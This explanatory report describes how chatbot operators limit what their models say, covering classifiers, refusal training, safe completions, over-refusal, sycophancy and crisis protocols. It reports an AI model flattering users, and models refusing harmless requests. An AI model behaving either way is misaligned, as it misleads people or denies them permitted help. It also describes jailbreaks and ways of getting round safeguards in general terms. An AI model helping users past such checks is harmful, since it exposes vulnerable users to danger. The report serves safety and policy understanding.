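# How AI companies control what chatbots say, and how regulators can require it

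## What does a company control in a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known are general assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Others, such as Character.AI and Replika, are companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. People confide in the general assistants too.

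Companies train chatbots to decline requests for bomb-making instructions. They may also keep sexual content from a 14-year-old, show a helpline number to someone who mentions suicide, or suggest a break after a long session. An *output control* is any measure by which a company limits what its chatbot says, to whom, or for how long. Most legal duties fall on a chatbot's *operator*, the company that makes it available to users. Since 2025, governments have begun to require output controls that operators used to choose for themselves.

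### Who uses chatbots, and for what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them every day, and 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier. More adults use chatbots to search for information (42%) than for emotional support or advice (10%) or companionship (4%), according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of the youngest adults use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those over 65.

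(A figure of 14% for companionship and support together also circulates. It comes from JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which cites Pew and appears to have added the 10% to the 4%. Some people presumably gave both answers, so the true share is probably lower.)

Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used them in autumn 2025, most often to look things up or get help with schoolwork. Only about half of parents thought their teenager did. Younger children also use them, although the most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a survey in which 36% of 9-year-olds had tried one.

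The share of young people who take their troubles to a chatbot depends heavily on how the question is worded, and broader questions produce higher figures. Pew asked teenagers about "emotional support or advice" and got 12%. The research organisation RAND asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought advice or help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2% said yes, up from 13.1% a year before. That is about 8.2 million young Americans, and about the same share as had received professional counselling. Nearly two-thirds of these users had told nobody, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, in which nearly two-thirds used chatbots for companionship or in moments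 of stress and loneliness as well as for schoolwork. Broader questions also produce higher figures for adults. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University counts 27% of American internet users as having social interactions with AI.

### Why governments took an interest

Deaths drew the most attention. The families of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, sued the makers of Character.AI and ChatGPT after the boys' suicides, and other families later sued too. JCOTS counted five wrongful death suits against OpenAI by November 2025. It is much less certain whether chatbots cause such harm across the population. Students who turn to AI when in distress report worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts, but the JED Foundation's head of research told NPR that the data cannot show whether chatbot use worsens students' mental health or students already in distress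 are more likely to use chatbots.

Sexual content reaching minors was another reason to control chatbots. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots "romantic or sensual" exchanges with children, and that xAI launched a sexually explicit companion in an app rated suitable for 12-year-olds. Security officials worry about dangerous technical help. OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

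More than 30 American state legislatures took up almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and JCOTS counted 16 states with new laws by the end of July.

### One message, from keyboard to reply

Suppose a 16-year-old uploads a photo of a packet of painkillers to a chatbot and types, "How many of these can I take at once?" She may have a headache, or she may be thinking of killing herself. A company can affect the reply at nine points, some of them before she types anything.

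The user's *account* comes first, because the company has already put it in an age category. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. An account can change category as OpenAI revises its estimates, and an adult can verify their age to leave the teenage version. A user's past behaviour can also affect what the chatbot will answer. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers a high cybersecurity risk.

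The operator's software puts a *system prompt* before the user's message. This is a block of written instructions that the user normally does not see. It might describe a character for the chatbot to play, limit the chatbot to discussing a bank's products, or state that the user is a minor. Operators like system prompts because they are easy to write and quick to change. But they are a fairly weak control, because they are only part of the text that influences the model's replies, and a long conversation can influence those replies in the opposite direction.

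An *input classifier* then checks the message. A classifier is a separate model that only attaches a label, such as "possible suicide risk", to a message, a conversation or an account. Anthropic compares it to the spam filter in an email inbox. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and that the company can run several at once, each looking for one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic may add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in rare cases, stop Claude from answering. OpenAI scans uploads as well as text, so it checks the photograph of the packet too. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company usually responds to a flag by either warning the user or blocking the reply.

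The company can also *choose which model answers*. Routing means sending a flagged conversation to another model, a helpline or a human reviewer. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would pass sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a change covered in BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*.

The *trained model* then generates the reply. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on a huge set of numbers called *weights*, which the developer sets through training, first on enormous quantities of text and then on examples and ratings of good replies. Developers use that later training to make a model decline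 certain requests and to adapt its behaviour to the user's age. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to avoid romantic role-play with users thought to be under 18, and to steer a teenager who seems to need support towards parents, teachers or counsellors.

None of this is a rule in the ordinary sense, because nobody can open the model's weights and find a line that forbids dosage advice. The software generates replies using probabilities, so the same question can get different answers at different times, and even the developer cannot know beforehand what a given reply will be. Training makes bad answers rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that this girl will get a good answer about this packet.

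A company can also check the chatbot's reply with an *output classifier*, which can score the text token by token as the model produces it and stop the reply partway. Unlike an input classifier, it can catch a harmful answer to a question that looks harmless.

*Memory* may matter most in this case. If the girl wrote last week that she could not go on, her question about pills has a very different meaning, but the chatbot can take that into account only if something connects the two conversations. OpenAI has built a safeguard called safety context, which brings together warning signs from separate conversations. The company also decides what the chatbot itself remembers between conversations, and OpenAI lets parents switch memory off for a linked teenage account. Stored history could reveal a crisis, but it also makes a companion chatbot feel like an old friend.

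*Session rules* govern how long people use a chatbot, regardless of the content. An operator can cap hours of use, close the service at night, or suggest a break, as ChatGPT does for teenagers after extended use.

*Human review* comes last, usually after the reply has gone out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff then look at the context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or investigate further. They may alert a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager in acute distress, and they notify the police when they see an imminent and credible risk to others. Deciding whether a risk is imminent and credible takes judgement. Months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account over scenarios of gun violence. About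 a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their standard.

Few operators control all nine points. A small company that rents a model over the internet can set its own age checks, system prompt and session rules, but it cannot alter the weights. The developer also keeps some control over its customers. OpenAI scores business customers' requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly triggers high scores, OpenAI warns it and then, usually after seven days, cuts off its access.

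### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A classifier typically gives a conversation a score, say between 0 and 1, and the company sets the *threshold*, the score at which a conversation is flagged. A *false positive* is a conversation that was flagged but should have been left alone, and a *false negative* is one that should have been flagged but was missed. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

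Take an invented example. Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 involve a real risk of suicide and 9,900 do not. The same classifier, at three thresholds, might perform like this:

| Threshold | Real risks flagged | Real risks missed (false negatives) | Harmless conversations flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 990 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 198 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

At the lowest threshold, the classifier flags nearly everyone at risk, but more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. This happens with any rare danger, because a small error rate among the 9,900 people not at risk produces more flags than a high success rate among the 100 who are. At the highest threshold, most flags are right, but the classifier misses half the people at risk.

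The best row depends on what a flag triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone with a headache does little harm, so a low threshold makes sense. Sending the police to the wrong house does far more harm, so it calls for a higher threshold. A company can therefore run one classifier with several thresholds, each tied to a different action. It can also decide in advance which error it prefers. OpenAI has said that when it is unsure of a user's age, it will choose the under-18 version, accepting that some adults will be misclassified.

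Real systems show the same trade-off between letting dangerous requests through and refusing harmless ones. An early Anthropic system for blocking dangerous requests withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused far too many harmless questions. The revised version, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by only 0.38% and held up about as well, though it was tested on synthetic attacks. A trained model makes the same two errors even without a separate classifier. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra handled 99.8% of the most dangerous requests safely, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%. A company can reduce both errors at once with better training or a better classifier, but not by moving the threshold.

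### Controls inside the model and around it

Of the nine points, only the trained model is in the weights. The rest are software and staff on the company's service. Developers often test the model by itself, so their safety figures may not reflect the whole service. OpenAI ran its main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra without the outer safeguards, and its tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) also measure only one of several layers. The outer layers can make a large difference. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

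When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Alibaba has done with Qwen3, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine. The download includes the refusal training but not the age category, classifiers, routing, session limits or human reviewers, and whoever runs the model can write any system prompt they like. They can also retrain it, which no longer takes a laboratory. One of OpenAI's benchmarks gives an AI agent a small downloadable model, a single graphics processor and five hours to improve the model at a chosen task. Someone could use similar means to train refusals away.

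A law can still regulate a business that downloads a model and builds a companion app on it, because that business is an operator with its own accounts and users. A law can also require a developer to train and test a model before publishing its weights. But no law can ensure that a private copy on a teenager's laptop, where no company sees the messages, has a working age check or suicide helpline. The developer also cannot recall the copies if someone finds a flaw later. Holding developers responsible for outer controls such as age checks and helplines in every copy would in effect ban publishing weights, including for researchers and small companies.

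## How do companies make a chatbot refuse?

Since 2022, developers have tried several ways of training a model to refuse. They first showed models examples of refusals, then had models reason about written policies, and OpenAI now grades the model's reply more than the user's request. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data beforehand, or put classifiers around the finished model.

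### Removing material from the training data

If a model never learns a dangerous skill, no prompt can get the model to reveal it. A developer can therefore run keyword searches or a classifier that needs little compute over the training text and remove whatever they flag.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering material on biological threats out of pretraining data, the text a model learns from first. The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. This resistance matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain them. A group with enough money and the right documents could still retrain a model for longer than the researchers did.

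Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has measured how much skill such a cut removes. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company took cyberattack material out of the model's training before publishing its weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3. The released version therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 that the model would have had without the cuts.

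The cut probably did so little for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so it started with whatever K3 had learned from its pretraining data. Second, attacking software uses the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot was trying to make the model a better programmer. Moonshot succeeded, with K3.1 Pro scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5.

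A cut like this takes some help away from security professionals who defend their own systems, while an attacker can switch to another model. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. But Moonshot could not have relied on refusals alone. British and American government institutes tested K3 and found that it helped with exploits and offensive operations without pushback, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

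Removing material from the training data suits narrow technical knowledge. It would be a poor way to handle suicide, because a chatbot trained without any material on the subject could not recognise someone in danger. For most sensitive subjects, developers have to leave the material in and train the model to use it well.

### Example refusals and ratings

Developers first made chatbots refuse by fine-tuning them, which means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs a request with a good reply, such as a short refusal to someone who asks for help building a bomb. The training software adjusts the weights so that the model gives each token of the good reply a higher probability. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples made a small open model much safer, but that too many made it refuse harmless requests that looked like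 dangerous ones.

No set of examples covers everything people ask, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a scoring system rates them, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated replies more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. The developer then uses the reward model to score far more replies than people could read.

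Human ratings are slow to collect, and raters disagree. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies against a written list of principles. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, split a policy into small statements that a model can check one at a time, such as whether the chatbot lectures the user when it refuses. When a model does the rating, a company can change a rule by rewriting a sentence and running the training again. But whether people or models rate the replies, the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well, including things that nobody meant to reward.

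### Reasoning over a policy

Late in 2024 OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment* for its o1 and o3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Every training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, that has a written policy. OpenAI attaches the policy to the request, asks a model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which can also see the policy, throws out unsafe answers.

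OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains the model on the request, the reasoning about the policy, and the answer. The model learns to go through the relevant rules even when they don't appear in the conversation. OpenAI then trains it further with reinforcement learning. This process should help the model handle requests unlike any in the training set, because it has practised applying rules as well as copying refusals. But o3 still learned to either comply or refuse, largely by judging the user's intent.

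### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of that choice with a question about fireworks. A user asked OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, which either a technician preparing a display or someone building a bomb might need. The model answered in full, with calculations and a list of parts that could have helped a bomber. When a second message asked for the same information but sounded more threatening, o3 replied only that it could not help, even though the user could still have been a technician.

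OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce a *safe completion*, the most helpful reply that stays within the safety policy. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, explained why, and pointed the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets. It also offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. This reply lets a technician continue the job through the proper channels without teaching a bomber much.

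The early part of the training resembles deliberative alignment, except that the model chooses among answering fully, answering in general terms, and refusing with a suggestion of something else. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the two multiplied together:

*r = h × s*

With invented scores, the fireworks question might look like this:

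| Reply | Safety (*s*) | Helpfulness (*h*) | Reward (*h × s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General advice with one borderline detail | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Standards, data sheets and a checklist, without figures | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, helpfulness cannot make up for a seriously unsafe reply. If OpenAI added them instead, the full specifications would earn 1.0, almost as much as the flat refusal's 1.1. Multiplying also makes a flat refusal a poor choice whenever a safe and useful alternative exists.

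OpenAI had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test is now whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on how to do something illegal. The model may therefore describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but it should refuse even general information if a user announces a plan to hurt someone.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe replies more often than o3 did, by nine percentage points on ambiguous requests and ten on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less harmful. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

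GPT-5 was a stronger model in general, so the new safety training may not explain all of this. A fairer comparison used two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. But it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts.

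*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes adjusting the model's internal calculations as it writes, so that it still firmly refuses harmful requests but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### Classifiers as a second layer

Users can find wordings that get past a model's trained refusals, and refusals may also weaken in long chats. Companies therefore run separate classifiers over the conversation. Anthropic has described its version, Constitutional Classifiers, in detail.

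Anthropic trains two classifiers, starting from a "constitution", which here means a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes sample requests and replies for each category, and other software translates and rephrases them. Anthropic then adds many harmless conversations and trains the classifiers on the combined set. To cover a new danger, it can edit the list and generate new examples.

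The first classifier reads the user's request. The second reads the reply as the chatbot produces it, and estimates after each token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The user can therefore start reading at once, but may already have seen part of a reply by the time the software stops it.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could break an early version. The 405 participants tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testing exposed an ordinary software bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply. Even a perfect classifier would not have stopped those tokens, so a company needs to test the whole service.

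The revised version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points but added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic later reported that one participant in a bug bounty found a universal jailbreak against it, a strategy that works across many forbidden questions.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. The original output classifier checked the reply without the question, so it could miss replies that are recognisably dangerous only when read with the question. The new *exchange classifier* checks both together. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the original pair of classifiers. That is about half the rate, although two cases are very few to base a rate on.

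The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, so Anthropic split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier screens everything, and a better one examines only what the first flags, which was about a tenth of traffic in one version. The first stage can be oversensitive because its false positives only lead to a check by the second.

The final version makes the first stage cheaper still by using a *linear probe*. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out each token. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

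*p = σ(w · a + b)*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and *σ* is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The chatbot has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, Anthropic averages the probe's results over several tokens so that one odd word does not get a whole reply flagged.

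The finished system flagged one in 2,000 real exchanges and needed a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing. Based on the first system's costs, it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. In 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a strategy that drew out all eight target answers in full detail. Outside the bounty, experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

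All these results concern questions about weapons, where Anthropic can list fairly precisely what it wants to block. They show little about how well a classifier would handle a question like the one from the girl with the packet of painkillers. Most people ask that question for harmless reasons, but a few urgently need help.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

*Over-refusal* means declining requests that a chatbot should answer. Researchers often measure it with harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. A well-known set from 2023 includes "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A company can also count refusals in real traffic, or run a new classifier on that traffic without letting it block anything and count what it would have blocked. Anthropic did this with its newer classifiers, which flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those exchanges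 may really have been dangerous, so the true rate of mistakes could be lower.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusal rates can't be compared directly because they cover different sets of requests. GPT-6 Astra's 2.2% rate covers only harmless biology requests, while Anthropic's 0.05% covers all its traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. A classifier could block every question from virologists and still flag a tiny share of all messages. Figures for the groups most likely to be refused by mistake, such as biologists and security researchers, are more informative than an average over all users.

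Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how a company can move between the two kinds of error. The US government imposed export controls on the model in June 2026 because of a jailbreak. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) warned that the classifier might also produce more false positives.

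In August Anthropic adjusted Claude Fable 5's biology classifiers, which had been restricting many harmless questions. In the company's tests, the change cut the number of biology questions that triggered a downgraded service by 85%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026). Fable 5 still limits requests about specialist biological research and drug development, which restricts some of the scientists who could benefit most from the model.

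Safe completions make over-refusal harder to count. If a chemist asks for an exact procedure and gets a polite overview, the chatbot has not refused, but the chemist still lacks the procedure. Yuan and colleagues therefore grade the helpfulness of safe replies from 1, for a flat refusal, to 4, for a full answer. On malicious requests, their safe-completion model gained more than a point. Some of that gain comes from the scale, because general safety advice earns a 2 even when it doesn't help with the user's stated task.

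### Published behaviour rules

Before a company can train or test a model for good behaviour, it has to describe what good behaviour is. OpenAI publishes its description, called the Model Spec. The Spec includes a *chain of command* for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build on the model can direct it within those limits, and users can direct it within whatever the developer allows. If a developer sets up a chatbot to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, the chatbot should write one. Many of the rules are defaults that a developer or user can change, so the same model can behave differently in two apps without breaking the Spec.

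In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults
- be open about what they can expect from the chatbot

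The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual role-play, dangerous activities, drugs, body image and eating disorders, and when a teenager asks for help keeping unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft and said that trusted adults should supervise and discuss young people's use of AI, which no rule for the model can ensure. OpenAI has since released teen safety policies that outside developers can use with gpt-oss-safeguard, its downloadable classifier.

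On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. OpenAI also added guidance on how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants, and dropped most of its detailed rules on style.

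The new layout may make the changes look more important than they are. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute limits and much the same chain of command. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character more.

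Publishing rules lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what the company intended. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) had measured the gap for earlier models and an earlier Spec. They wrote 596 short conversations to test 225 parts of the document and had GPT-5 grade each reply from 1 to 7, counting only a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5's reasoning version in 89%. GPT-5.4's reasoning version, one of the newest they tested, complied in 87%, so compliance had stopped rising.

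This does not mean that 13% of ChatGPT's replies broke the rules, because Guo and Wolfe gave every test equal weight, whether it concerned a haiku or a safety risk, and did not try to match how often such situations occur. They also used simple everyday requests with no trickery, so ChatGPT may break the rules more often when users try to get round them. OpenAI wrote the rules and the test, and supplied the model that graded the results.

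### Why flattery is harder to remove

In its October 2026 rules, OpenAI also asks the model not to say things just to please people. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*. It includes praising people excessively, agreeing with false claims and endorsing bad decisions.

The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted ChatGPT replies that praised absurd business plans and congratulated people on stopping their medication. On 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version.

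In its post-mortem, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes to training. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated test results had looked good before the release, and people in a small trial had seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

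Raters can help train a chatbot to refuse bomb-making requests because they can recognise the instructions and mark them down. Flattery is harder to train away because raters tend to prefer it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on users' approval, or judges a new model by how often people return, will therefore tend to get more flattery.

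Flattery is also hard to define. "That's a great plan" is flattery only if the plan is bad, so a classifier would have to judge the plan as well as the words. Anyone enforcing New York's ban on flattery towards minors faces the same difficulty. Training a chatbot too hard against flattery could make it find fault with everything, or make it cold to people who need kindness.

Developers can reduce flattery once they measure it. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a test designed to provoke flattery, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that the new model was colder. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days and then made GPT-5 warmer.

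Emotional dependence is even harder to prevent, because it can develop without a single bad reply. Kind answers to a lonely person may each be right, but after a hundred of them they may be keeping that person from calling a friend. In October 2025, OpenAI tested its models on difficult conversations with users who seemed to be relying on ChatGPT emotionally. The original GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted only 50% of the time, even though it had already been trained against sycophancy. An updated version scored 97%. The scores measure what the chatbot writes, for instance whether it encourages contact with other people. To find out whether users then make that contact, researchers would have to follow them for months.

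## How does a chatbot respond to a user in crisis?

An operator's *crisis protocol* is its set procedure for responding to users who mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In ChatGPT's protocol, software first looks for signs of danger and may pass the conversation to a different model, which should reply with care and suggest a helpline. In a small number of cases, OpenAI's staff review the conversation, and the company may alert a parent, a friend or the police.

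### Detecting danger in a message

Some messages, such as "I want to kill myself", leave little doubt that a user is in crisis. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) lists less obvious signs that clinicians listen for, such as feeling like a burden or feeling cut off from other people. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote this primer for a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held at OpenAI's offices. The best predictor of suicide is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts, but most chatbots have no access to that history. People can also move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation.

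Companies look for signs of a crisis in different ways. After the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI introduced a pop-up that suggests a suicide helpline when the software detects certain keywords, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Keywords are easy to check for, but they miss people who describe their despair in other words. The companion app CHAI scans every user message as it arrives, according to CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services*.

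Anthropic runs a small classifier over conversations with Claude. Under Anthropic's published protocol, it looks for suicidal users, people who want to help a friend in distress, and people writing fiction about suicide. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. An unneeded offer does little harm because the classifier only triggers a banner with helpline details, which the user can dismiss.

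OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and also runs classifiers that block replies that break the rules, with stronger protections for minors and for people who have not logged in. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some replies that should have been blocked had got through, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds for blocking.

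Users can also disguise what they are asking. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by saying he was a student doing research. A classifier that processes only that message is unlikely to flag it.

### Detecting danger across conversations

OpenAI's safeguards work best in short exchanges. In the same 2025 post, the company said that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the rules.

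One reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and tends to stay consistent with them. If those replies went along with someone's despair, the next one may too. Anthropic compares changing course to steering a ship that is already moving. The company tests this by having newer models continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered well in 91% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%.

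In Anthropic's other tests, its Claude models also did worse in longer conversations. When a single message showed clear risk, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both responded appropriately about 99% of the time. Over several messages, Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 78%. Some of that drop may come from stricter marking, because the longer tests also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Anthropic published these figures in December 2025 and has since released newer models.

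OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports progress on long conversations, with over 95% reliability on a set of difficult ones. But signs of danger can also be spread over several chats. For example, the girl with the packet of painkillers might have written last week that she could not go on.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the company's answer, *safety summaries*. A model trained for safety work writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses the notes in later chats, but only when they are relevant to a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI stores them separately from the memory that personalises replies and keeps them for a limited, unspecified time. With such a note, ChatGPT could treat the girl's question as a possible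 warning sign and ask how she is before discussing painkillers.

OpenAI tested the update on conversations that imitate high-risk situations. When the signs were spread over several chats, safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within one long chat, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies that were safe before or after the update. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave most replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%.

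The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some presumably contained mistakes, which could carry over from one of a user's chats to the next. OpenAI found that users in ordinary conversations had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

### Switching to another model

ChatGPT users can choose among several models, some of which handle distress better than others. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) explains that in the company's tests, reasoning models followed safety rules more consistently and were harder to trick. By October OpenAI was also sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it had just updated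 to handle them.

The switch applies to one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the change is temporary and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone who doesn't ask may notice that the chatbot's manner has changed without knowing why. That could unsettle a person in distress, particularly one who had grown attached to the model they chose.

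### What the chatbot says

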